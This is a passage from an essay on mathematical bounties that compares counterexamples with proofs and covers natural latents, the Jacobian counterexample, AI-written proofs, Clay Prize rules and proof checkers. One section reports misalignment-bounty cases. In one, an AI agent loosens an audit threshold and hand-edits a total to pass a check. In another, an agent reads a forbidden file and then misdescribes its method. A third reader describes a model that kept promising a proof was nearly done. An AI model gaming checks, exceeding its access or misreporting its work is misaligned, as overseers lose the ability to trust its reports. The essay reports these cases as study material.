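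In 2026, another commenter presented a different counterexample, with a preprint and code, and asked the authors to assess it under the terms for partial payment. In this example, A is a string of n random bits, and B is the same string except that it is blank with probability ε. Each bit of the string is a redund with error ε, since A determines it and so does B unless B is blank. The commenter argued that Ω must retain all n bits even when B is blank, giving an error of about nε, which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε once the string is long enough.

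That summary omits a choice of Ω that can have a smaller error. If Ω is a copy of B, it captures every redund, and its only error is the uncertainty about whether B is blank. When ε is 0.01, this is 0.081 bits, or about 8ε, however long the string is. For the counterexample to rule out every fixed multiple of ε as an error bound, ε has to shrink as the string grows. With 1,000 bits and ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, copying A and copying B both give an error of about 1,000ε. Ω could hide whether B is blank by sometimes being blank when B is not, but it would then lose the whole string in those cases, which the second condition allows only very rarely. So the conclusion holds, even though the stated error of nε is too high for long strings when ε is fixed.

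The counterexample with noisy bits rules out more than the one with blanks. With blanks, copying B keeps the error to roughly ε × log₂(1/ε), which still shrinks to zero with ε, so someone could hope for a weaker theorem with a bound of that form. The noisy bits rule that out too. By the authors' standard for partial payment, the unfinished sketch from 2025 was therefore worth more than the fuller argument from 2026. The authors would also have to decide whether the first commenter deserved a share for the basic idea that combining many redunds with small errors can produce a large error.

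There is no sign that they have decided any of this or paid anyone. When Lorell announced his machine-checked proof in August 2026, a reader asked whether there had been any progress on redunds, perhaps by rephrasing the conjecture. Lorell replied but did not answer that question. The announcement of the second bounty still offered $500 for a proof.

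## Why a counterexample is usually easier to settle than a proof

A counterexample is normally easier to judge than a proof. A claim about all cases is false if it fails in one, and anyone who can work out that case can confirm the failure. A proof has to cover every case, and a single wrong step can leave the whole claim unproved. Even so, Wentworth and Lorell have not publicly judged either counterexample to their second conjecture.

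### Three points that land in one place

The Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 according to Fortune (2026), is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches or squashes space around each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map sends any two points to different places, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map reverses it.

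In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample that came out of work with the company's model Claude Fable. It takes x, y and z and returns three numbers. With u standing for 1 + xy, they are:

- u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. At the second point, u is −1/2, and the coordinates of the result are −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

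The other thing to check is the determinant. It could have as many as 1,329 terms containing x, y or z, but they all cancel and leave −2. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called the whole check "an extremely quick verification". Alpöge posted the map on a Sunday afternoon, and others had confirmed it by the next morning in London. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it with the proof checker Isabelle, and Lean versions appeared the same day.

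People could check the map without knowing why it works, which Tao wrote his post afterwards to explain. If you multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, you get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the one you started with, so three starting points give the same result. But if you change the two polynomials only slightly, you can still tell which factor is which, so nearby starting points give different results. Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step between this idea and the final map, but that doesn't make the counterexample any less certain.

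### What a reader of a proof has to check

In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 others that needed repairs, which they considered normal for research at this level. One of the papers proves in 62 pages that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other results from the same release, so a careful reader has to check those too.

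Finding an error in a proof doesn't settle whether the claim is true. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* observes that flawed proofs of true claims seem much more common than false claims. The natural latents conjecture fits that pattern, since Lorell proved a version of it ten months after Gillen and Harwood refuted the lemma about resampling.

One reader of Lorell's announcement had tried to prove the same theorem with Claude Fable. After about two weeks of prompting, the model reported a proof with a large constant. It also found and fixed flaws in its own argument dozens of times. The reader asked for a Lean version, and for another week the model reported that it needed only a couple more sessions. The reader gave up without knowing how much of the proof was correct.

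Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, a counterexample to one of its problems goes through the same evaluation procedure as a proof, even though a counterexample is usually easier to settle. This is presumably because certainty matters more than speed when a million dollars is at stake.

### A refutation with four outcomes

Lorell's theorem limits the total error of a deterministic natural latent. A commenter on the announcement disliked adding the errors together and wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error would be no larger than the stochastic latent's and its redundancy errors would be at most some constant times the stochastic ones. Another reader replied with a refutation written by Claude Opus 5, and admitted that they didn't understand the mathematics.

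Let A be a fair random bit, and let B be a copy of it that is wrong with probability q. (The model called them X and Y.) The stochastic latent Λ reveals A with probability λ and is otherwise blank, and whether it reveals A is pure chance. Suppose q and λ are both 0.1. The errors of Λ are then easy to work out:

- A and B share 0.531 bits. Λ explains this only when it reveals A, so 90% of it remains, and the mediation error is 0.478 bits.
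- Someone who knows B still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about A. Λ removes that uncertainty one time in ten, so this redundancy error is 0.047 bits.
- Someone who knows A learns nothing more about Λ from B, so the other redundancy error is zero.

The task is now to find the best function of A and B with a mediation error of at most 0.478 bits. A constant leaves all 0.531 bits unexplained, so it doesn't qualify.

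Arranging the four possible outcomes in a ring (00, 01, 11, 10 and back to 00) deals with every other function at once. Neighbouring outcomes have either the same A or the same B. A non-constant function must change value at least twice around the ring, because it has to return to its starting value. At each change, someone who knows only the bit that the two neighbours share has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the function's value, because one neighbour is nine times as likely as the other. The shared bit has the relevant value half the time, so each change adds about 0.235 bits to one of the redundancy errors.

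Two changes add 0.469 bits. A copy of A has that total and no mediation error, so no allowed function does better. The total redundancy error is therefore ten times that of Λ. In general, a latent that reveals A with probability λ gives a ratio of 1/λ. That ratio is 1,000 when λ is one in a thousand, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks, so no constant can work.

The person who had proposed the stronger theorem accepted in the next reply that it was false. They could check the calculation themselves, so they didn't have to trust the model or the reader who had passed on its comment. In 2022, when ARC used counterexamples as an entry bar, ARC and its entrants had no such calculation to check because those counterexamples were descriptions of imaginary worlds.

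The refutation doesn't affect Lorell's theorem. The errors of Λ add up to 0.525 bits and those of a copy of A add up to 0.469 bits, so the copy, which is a deterministic latent, is better by the measure Lorell used.

### When the claim is that something exists

The ring was needed because the stronger theorem was only partly a claim about all cases. The theorem was that for *every* pair of variables and every stochastic latent, a good deterministic latent *exists*. The original conjecture has the same form. To refute it, you have to name a distribution and prove that every possible latent fails for it, which is itself a claim about all cases. OpenAI's paper about solutions in fractions is long for a similar reason, because proving that no algorithm exists requires ruling out every possible algorithm.

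With two bits, you could skip the ring and try all the functions, because a function amounts to a way of grouping the outcomes, and there are only 15 ways to group four outcomes. But if A and B have four values each, there are 16 outcomes and more than 10 billion ways to group them.

A 2025 attempt to refute the original conjecture failed at this step. The commenter who proposed it started with a hidden fair bit. A is the hidden bit, flipped with probability p = 0.9. B is also a copy of the hidden bit. With probability r = 0.44, B is flipped exactly when A is, and otherwise it is flipped independently with probability 0.9. The hidden bit is a stochastic natural latent with an error ε of about 0.091 bits.

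The commenter first compared this with three deterministic candidates and wrote that the hidden bit makes A and B independent. Someone pointed out that it doesn't, because the two flips are related. The commenter agreed, rechecked the calculation with hand-written code, and listed seven candidates, all with errors above 5ε.

A follow-up comment gave an eighth candidate, a variable that is 1 when A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Its error is just over 2.5ε. The table lists the errors in bits.

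| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy, given A | Redundancy, given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden bit, by the stochastic definition | 0.089 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| The hidden bit, by the deterministic definition | 0.089 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| A constant | 0.528 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of A | 0 | 0 | 0.472 |
| 1 if A and B are both 1 | 0.007 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

If the latent is a copy of A, all the uncertainty falls on someone who knows only B. The eighth candidate divides the uncertainty equally between someone who knows only A and someone who knows only B. If A is 0, the latent must be 0, so someone who knows A is uncertain only in the other half of cases, and the same is true for B. The conjecture limits each error separately, so splitting the uncertainty almost halves the larger error, which is the one that matters.

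Here the person defending the conjecture had the easier task, because a single latent that anyone could check was enough to defeat the attempted refutation. The follow-up also reported that a computer search had found other distributions where the error was above 5ε, even with the new latent included among the candidates. Those didn't refute the conjecture either, as long as some untested latent might do better.

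### No sharp refutation of "roughly ε"

The word "roughly" in Wentworth and Lorell's offer also made refutation difficult, as a small example shows. Suppose three fair bits, A, B and Λ, all agree 74% of the time, and otherwise one of them, chosen at random, differs from the other two. Since the bits are interchangeable, the stochastic errors of Λ all equal the same value, ε = 0.092 bits. Any two of the bits disagree about 17% of the time. If the four values of (A, B) are arranged in a ring so that neighbors differ in one bit, each change in a function's value between neighbors adds 0.333 bits to a redundancy error. Every function of A and B that isn't constant therefore has a redundancy error of at least 0.333 bits, and a constant has a mediation error of 0.335 bits. The smallest error possible for a function of A and B is about 3.6ε.

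So a bound of 3ε fails, at least for latents that are functions of A and B. (The definition also allows a latent to contain a little randomness, which the ring argument doesn't cover.) But someone who submitted this in 2025 could not have claimed to refute the conjecture, because the authors could have replied that 4ε is still roughly ε. They could have said the same about 6ε if someone had found a worse case.

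No single distribution can refute the conjecture. If the best deterministic error is 50 times the stochastic one, the conjecture could still hold with a constant of 51. To rule out every constant, you need an infinite sequence of distributions in which the ratio grows without bound, like the one you get by shrinking λ in the model's refutation.

We now know that no such series exists for the original conjecture, because Lorell's theorem and the later improvements guarantee an error of at most 288ε. The conjecture is therefore true if "roughly ε" can mean 288ε, and apparently false if it can mean no more than 3ε. The offer didn't specify how large a multiple of ε would still count as "roughly ε".

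### What remains to ask, and to pay for

Even an undisputed counterexample settles only the statement it contradicts. Alpöge's map has three variables, and Tao notes that the Jacobian conjecture is also false in every higher dimension but still open for two variables. Someone who had offered a prize for settling the conjecture as usually stated should pay for the map, but they might still want to know about two variables and would have to decide whether that was worth a second prize.

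Claude Opus 5 described the failure of the stronger theorem as "knife-edge" and listed changes that would avoid it. One change would allow the deterministic latent's mediation error to be up to twice the stochastic latent's. If λ is at most 1/2, a constant then qualifies and has no redundancy error. If λ is larger, the ratio 1/λ is below 2. The example doesn't refute the weakened theorem in either case. The proposer was already considering a weaker version and still preferred it to a theorem about the sum of the errors.

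The 2025 bounty would have paid for a counterexample according to how thoroughly it removed hope for similar conjectures. By that standard, the model's refutation deserves very little, even though it is complete and correct, because it doesn't rule out almost any of the nearby conjectures. The example with a thousand noisy bits deserves much more, since it rules out every bound of the kind the authors wanted. To set a fair payment, an author-judge has to consider conjectures nobody has written down yet, and being able to check the counterexample easily doesn't help much with that.

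The wording of a problem can cause trouble even when its author has no money at stake. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many open problems when he died in 1996. Some were ambiguous or unclear, and nobody can ask him what he meant. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, worked out the most sensible version of each. Without that work, someone could refute a carelessly worded statement and learn nothing about the question Erdős meant to ask.

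### Easy to check and easy to find

A counterexample can take decades to find even if it takes only minutes to check. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* describes the Jacobian counterexample this way and suggests that the AI combined a kind of learned intuition with extensive computer search. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force, because a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients and all 1,329 unwanted terms in the determinant have to vanish at once.

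Quick checking helps the search because you can test each guess and move on. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes this advantage as being able to keep guessing until you find the one object you need. The article reports on an August 2026 blog post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who added that language models can also find proofs of difficult statements. The advantage is smaller for a conjecture like the one about natural latents, where each guess at a distribution requires a second search through its latents.

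*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, and people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. If the systems succeeded mainly by guessing and checking, you would expect most of their results to be counterexamples. But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release.

That share doesn't measure how hard it is to find a counterexample when one exists. Mathematicians usually conjecture things they have reason to believe, so many open conjectures may have no counterexample. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, but nobody knows how many of them rest on false claims, so we can't calculate how often it found a counterexample when one existed. The low share is still evidence against the idea that AI is good only at producing the answers that are easiest to check.

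### Examples that still needed judges

Outside mathematics, most of the judging may remain after someone submits a concrete example. In August and September 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour by AI systems, ran a bounty for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Such an example resembles a counterexample, since one recorded case is enough to refute the claim that agents always do what people intend. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report in *Misalignment Bounty* that Palisade received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. One received $1,000, three received $500 and five received $250, for a total of $3,750.

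Each contributor submitted a prompt and an isolated software environment. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's model o3 in that environment, had a language model look for genuine misbehaviour in the logs, and then had people review all the examples. Running the agent showed what it did, but Palisade also used eight criteria to decide whether the behaviour deserved a prize. For instance, it had to be new, plausible and explainable in two or three sentences. Palisade also wanted examples that the public would share, which has nothing to do with whether an example is genuine.

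One $500 winning entry shows how much a judge had to interpret. In it, an agent had to audit a list of transactions, and a checking program rejected its first report for finding too few anomalies. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspiciously large payment from 10,000 to 1,000. The audit program then listed five anomalies but, because of a real bug, still gave the total as zero. The agent changed the zero to a five by hand and passed the check. It later fixed the bug but never restored the threshold.

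Only two of the five listed transactions would have counted as anomalies under the original rules. The edit to the total might look harmless on its own, because the corrected total matched the list. To see the misbehaviour, the judge had to notice that the agent had changed the threshold and decide that it should not have done so.

In one of the $250 winners, the agent had to guess a secret number. It read the number in a file it was not supposed to open, made one wrong guess before the right one, and then wrote that it had used an ordinary search strategy. The prompt had told the agent that the judges would read only its description of its method. One of Palisade's criteria was that misbehaviour should arise without contrived prompts, and people could reasonably disagree about whether this prompt met that criterion.

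Turtayev and colleagues mark suggestive wording in the winning prompts in red so readers can judge how strongly each one pushed the agent. They also acknowledge that contributors could keep refining a submission until it passed. This matters because an agent that misbehaves once after a hundred rewrites of the prompt is weaker evidence about ordinary use than one that misbehaves on the first try. A mathematical counterexample, such as the map that refuted the Jacobian conjecture, is valid regardless of how many failed attempts came before it.

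## Whether the author, a committee or a proof checker should decide

In all four theory bounties, the people who posed the problem also judged the answers. They could have asked a committee to judge, or accepted only proofs that pass a proof checker. Either choice would have prevented some disputes and caused others.

### The author's reasons to pay

A problem's author knows what the answer is for. In 2023 this knowledge let ARC pay for a related result and for an argument that ARC's target was unattainable. Neither answered ARC's questions, so a judge who went only by the questions would have rejected both.

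An author who judges entries also pays the prize, and so saves money by rejecting them. Rejecting a refutation may also spare the author embarrassment, because paying for it means admitting in public that a conjecture was wrong or badly worded. The entrant can do little about it, since hardly anyone would sue over $500, especially when the terms leave the decision to the author's judgement.

Economists have studied the same problem in employment, where a firm promises a bonus for good work that no court could measure. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, treat the bonus as a promise that the firm keeps only while it would lose more by breaking it than by paying. Workers who have seen the firm cheat stop trusting it to pay the bonus.

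In a simple version for bounties, an author posts one bounty after another, and each future round is worth V to the author after expenses. The author gives each round δ times the weight of the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is lower if the author is impatient or may not post again. If the author refuses to pay a bonus b that an entrant has earned, everyone stops taking part. The author then gains b now but loses V in every later round, a total loss of Vδ + Vδ² + Vδ³ + … = Vδ/(1−δ). Paying is therefore worthwhile when b is at most Vδ/(1−δ).

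With V = $100 and δ = 0.9, the limit is $100 × 0.9/0.1 = $900, so the author pays a $500 bonus. If δ drops to 0.8, the limit is $400 and the author refuses. An author who will post only one bounty has no later rounds to lose, so the limit is zero, and that author would pay no bonus if money were all that mattered.

Reputation also matters to real authors. Wentworth and Lorell publish their research on the same forum where a disappointed entrant would complain. ARC has recruited people who entered its contests, so it would lose potential colleagues as well as answers if it got a bad reputation. In 2022 it also paid much more than its rules required.

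But the model also assumes that everybody notices an unfair refusal and recognises it as unfair. If only half of the potential entrants would hold it against the author, the loss in the example falls from $900 to $450, and refusing leaves the author better off. Embarrassment also favours refusing, which is worth $950 to the author if admitting a mistake feels as bad as losing another $450. Silence is even harder to punish. Wentworth and Lorell have not ruled on either counterexample to their second conjecture, and a reader can't tell whether they disagree with the counterexamples, are busy or have lost interest.

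Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found that adding an objective measure can either support a discretionary bonus or undermine it. Suppose a proof checker settles $300 of the $500 prize. The author then has discretion over only $200, so entrants have less to worry about. But an author who has lost everyone's trust could still run bounties that rely entirely on a checker. If those were worth $60 a round, breaking a promise would cost the author only the remaining $40 a round, or $360 in total, which is too little to deter the author from withholding a discretionary bonus of $500.

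W. Bentley MacLeod's *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (2003) models a firm and a worker who may sincerely disagree about the quality of the work. A worker who feels cheated can retaliate at the firm's expense, and this threat gives the firm a reason to judge honestly. But if their opinions often differ, workers also retaliate against firms that judged honestly. The best contract then compresses pay, so good and very good work earn much the same. The three equal $500 awards in ARC's matrix contest would fit this pattern, but ARC never explained them.

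The author could remove their financial incentive to refuse payment by giving the $500 to a third party on the day of posting, with instructions to donate it to a charity if nobody has earned it by a fixed date. They might still refuse in order to save face. This remedy works less well if the author would have supported the charity anyway.

### What the Clay Mathematics Institute's procedure costs

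A committee has less reason than the author to protect the problem or the money. The Clay Mathematics Institute, for example, has already set aside its prize money, so the people judging a solution don't have to find a million dollars to pay for it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's current *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, which date from 2018, bar entrants from submitting anything to the institute and warn that they will get no guidance beyond the published document. Entrants have to publish in a refereed outlet, normally one that has named editors and sends papers to experts. During the two-year wait that follows, other mathematicians try to find mistakes. The institute looks for signs of acceptance in journal articles, conferences and awards. If it then decides that the solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts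 on the problem. The committee advises the institute, which makes the decision.

By then, many people with nothing to gain from the outcome have examined the argument, which is scrutiny an author-judge can't match. But the process is slow and does not prevent every dispute. According to MathWorld, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the prize in 2010. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) recounts that Perelman turned it down because the institute had not included Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own.

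The Clay Mathematics Institute's process is also secretive. People whose solutions the institute evaluates have no right to an explanation, and records of the deliberations stay closed for 50 years unless the institute's boards agree to release them. If the institute can't reach a decision, it may award nothing. New information can reopen the case, but only after another two years. P., the entrant who disputed ARC's verdict in the ELK contest, at least got a public discussion of it, but under the institute's rules would not have learned why the entry failed.

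Using a committee doesn't remove discretion either. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems. The Lean community verified it the next day. Two weeks later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomed the proof but defended the "unhurried nature" of the evaluation. It said the principles behind the rules were correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

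The rules require acceptance but do not mention understanding. Someone with a correct proof that nobody could follow might fairly call understanding an extra condition. The institute would still be entitled to impose it, because it alone interprets the rules and can change them. The condition suits a prize meant to deepen people's understanding of mathematics. It would suit Wentworth and Lorell's bounty less well, because they wanted to know whether they could rely on a theorem in their other work.

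This procedure could not work for a $500 prize. A journal may not want the answer, and the only members of the "global mathematics community" who read it may be a dozen people in a comment thread. Careful reading also takes too long. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood needed about 20 hours to find the flaw in the 2025 proof about natural latents. Three committee members who each spent that long would work 60 hours in total, and even the entire prize would pay them only a little over $8 an hour.

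Committee members might still disagree. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes five mathematicians who graded one AI-written proof. Four accepted it. The fifth rejected it because an important step relied on unnamed "standard comparison theorems", and they still disagreed after debating it. The research team avoided the problem by using a proof from another run of the model.

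A larger prize could pay for a review process between one author's judgment and the Clay procedure. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes First Proof, a project in which 30 referees reviewed 39 AI submissions. Two or three referees read each submission, and they could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. For a $500 prize, an author could reasonably ask one outsider to step in if there is a dispute.

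### A correct proof of the easier problem

A proof checker is quick, and an author's pride can't affect its result. Adamczewski and Bloom use one called Comparator for their benchmark of 68 open conjectures. It takes a trusted file containing the statement and an untrusted file containing the proof. It then confirms that both files have the same statement and underlying definitions, that the proof adds no assumptions, and that Lean's core program accepts every step, so nobody has to read the proof. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, with proofs checked this way, for $218 and $247, so an attempt on a hard problem can now cost less than a small bounty pays.

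A proof checker gives no partial credit. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that proving that a conjecture implies a famous open problem would often be considered the definitive word on that conjecture, but would earn nothing in their benchmark. None of ARC's three awards in 2023 could have come from a checker.

A checker also shifts the dispute from the proof to the problem statement. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover made by Harmonic, to prove number 124 on Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős's problems. The problem concerns several different bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

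The answer may depend on whether 1 counts as a power. Any base to the power of zero is 1, so in the version that Aristotle proved, the bases 3, 4 and 7 give you three 1s as well as 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. An earlier version, which Erdős published with three other mathematicians in 1996, excludes the 1s and possibly some of the next powers. Without the 1s, you can't make 8, for example, because 3, 4 and 7 give only 3, 4, 7, 10, 11 and 14, and every other power is bigger than 8.

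With the 1s, there is a short proof. List all the powers in increasing order: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. You can make every whole number as long as each power in the list is at most one more than the sum of those before it. Let x be any power in the list. For each base d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least x − 1, as required. Without the 1s, the guaranteed sum is smaller by one for each base, and the argument fails.

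Bloom commented on the result in a discussion among Lean users, Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). He accepted it as a correct answer to a question that Erdős asked in two little-known collections in 1997, but compared its difficulty to that of a competition problem. The result appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version in 1997 and written it down wrongly.

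The Lean file had a separate mistake, an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. A corrected file, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, states the two versions separately. The harder version also requires that the bases have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

If Erdős had offered $500 for the question as he wrote it in 1997, Alexeev would have earned the full amount. A proof checker would have confirmed the solution in moments, but it could not have detected that Erdős had posted the easy version.

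Problem 728 had a worse defect. It asked for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n, where C is any fixed positive number and a and b must each exceed a given fraction of n. (The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.) The wording allowed a = b = n. Both products are then n!·n!, so one divides the other, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large.

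The correction limits the amount by which a + b may exceed n to a certain multiple of log n, which excludes the trivial answer for large n. The corrected problem took more work to solve. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January 2026, building on a response from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. This was apparently the first Erdős problem that AI had solved on its own and for which no one had found an earlier solution.

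An AI system can sometimes both prove and disprove an ambiguous problem statement. Adamczewski and Bloom mention another Erdős problem that uses the word "density", which has several meanings for sets of whole numbers. An AI agent proved the claim under one meaning and disproved it under another, and it was still open under a third.

### How often statements miss

Google DeepMind maintains a library of thousands of problems in Lean, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) counts 291 statements in it that misrepresented the intended problem and were later fixed. About 87% of the mistakes came from the translation into Lean. One definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial also has a coefficient of zero for every power above its highest, and zero is even. No polynomial met the definition, so anyone could have "proved" any claim about all such polynomials.

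Most mistakes in a problem statement would not cost a bounty author money. An audit of 100 statements from the library found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven were valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and only three made the claim weaker. The audited statements were mostly solved problems and simple tests, so the figures may differ for open conjectures. Entrants can also waste weeks on an unprovable statement.

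When Feng and colleagues tried an AI agent on 700 Erdős problems in ordinary language, 63 of the 200 answers they could grade were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the intended question. At $500 for every technically correct answer, a bounty's author would have paid $31,500, including $25,000 for the 50 answers that missed the intended question. This example overstates the danger of misreadings, because many of them arose from definitions that Bloom's website explains and the agent had not seen. But at least one arose because Erdős's own paper had misstated the problem.

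Bounty authors should therefore not let entrants write the formal statement. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports that when Aristotle translated 823 textbook problems into Lean by itself, it produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its statements were correct. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) describes a better procedure, in which one AI reviewer compares the statement with its source clause by clause and another looks for loopholes that would make it easy to prove or refute. A bounty author could run both checks in an afternoon before posting.

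### Terms for a $500 bounty

An author should leave the problem statement in the offer as posted, in Lean if possible, and add each amendment below it with its date. Entrants would not have to search the comments for changes, as they did when ARC relaxed its precision requirement in 2023. For a month after an amendment, an answer to the previous version should still earn the prize. *Formal Conjectures* uses a similar system for its benchmark, in which a published version never changes and corrections go into the next one.

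By the end of 2023, ARC no longer expected to need the kind of matrix completion it had asked for. If the problem statement is frozen, an author who loses interest in this way still owes the full prize for any answer that arrives before the deadline.

The offer should also include a fixed payment, perhaps $50, for the first person who shows that the statement as posted fails for a reason the author did not intend. The commenter who found the 2 × 2 matrix that refuted ARC's first version would have earned it. An author who replied "That isn't what I meant" would still have to pay the entrant for finding the gap. The Clay Mathematics Institute may make a similar small award, but it doesn't fix the amount in advance.

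The disadvantage is that the author pays for typing errors as well as interesting mistakes. AI makes it easy to hunt for such errors, so the author needs to limit the number of these payments. The author would still save $450 by calling a real refutation a loophole.

A numerical threshold should replace words such as "reasonable" and "roughly". For the first natural latents bounty, Wentworth and Lorell could have offered $500 for a proof that each error is at most 10ε, $250 for at most 1,000ε and $100 for any larger fixed multiple of ε. The proof that Lorell announced in August 2026, which gives 5313ε, would have earned an outsider $100, and the later improvement to 288ε would have earned $250.

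Any such scale is partly arbitrary. A person who proves 11ε loses half the prize, although 11ε may be just as useful as 10ε. The author has to choose the numbers before knowing which multiples are achievable. The author also can't pay more for a proof that explains why the theorem is true unless the offer includes a bonus for that. The scale encourages people to work on the constant, even if the author would learn more from something else.

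Finally, the offer should name an arbiter from outside the project. If the author and an entrant disagree, or the author doesn't reply, the arbiter decides within 30 days. The arbiter should decide only whether the answer meets the statement in force, and the author can still pay extra for useful work that doesn't. A small fee for each dispute would be enough to pay the arbiter. An author who will post only one bounty can make their promise more credible by naming someone who arbitrates for many authors and so has a reputation to lose.

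An author who appoints an arbiter gives up the final decision on what the statement means, and may have to pay for an answer of no use to anyone. It may also be hard to find an arbiter who understands the problem but isn't a friend of one side. The person who had independently written the natural latents conjecture in Lean would have been a good choice for that bounty. An arbiter would have been much less useful in the ELK contest, where the main question was whether ARC needed a new counterexample. ARC had no exact statement to compare the entries with, and admitted that it had judged them somewhat inconsistently. An outsider could only have guessed what ARC would consider new.
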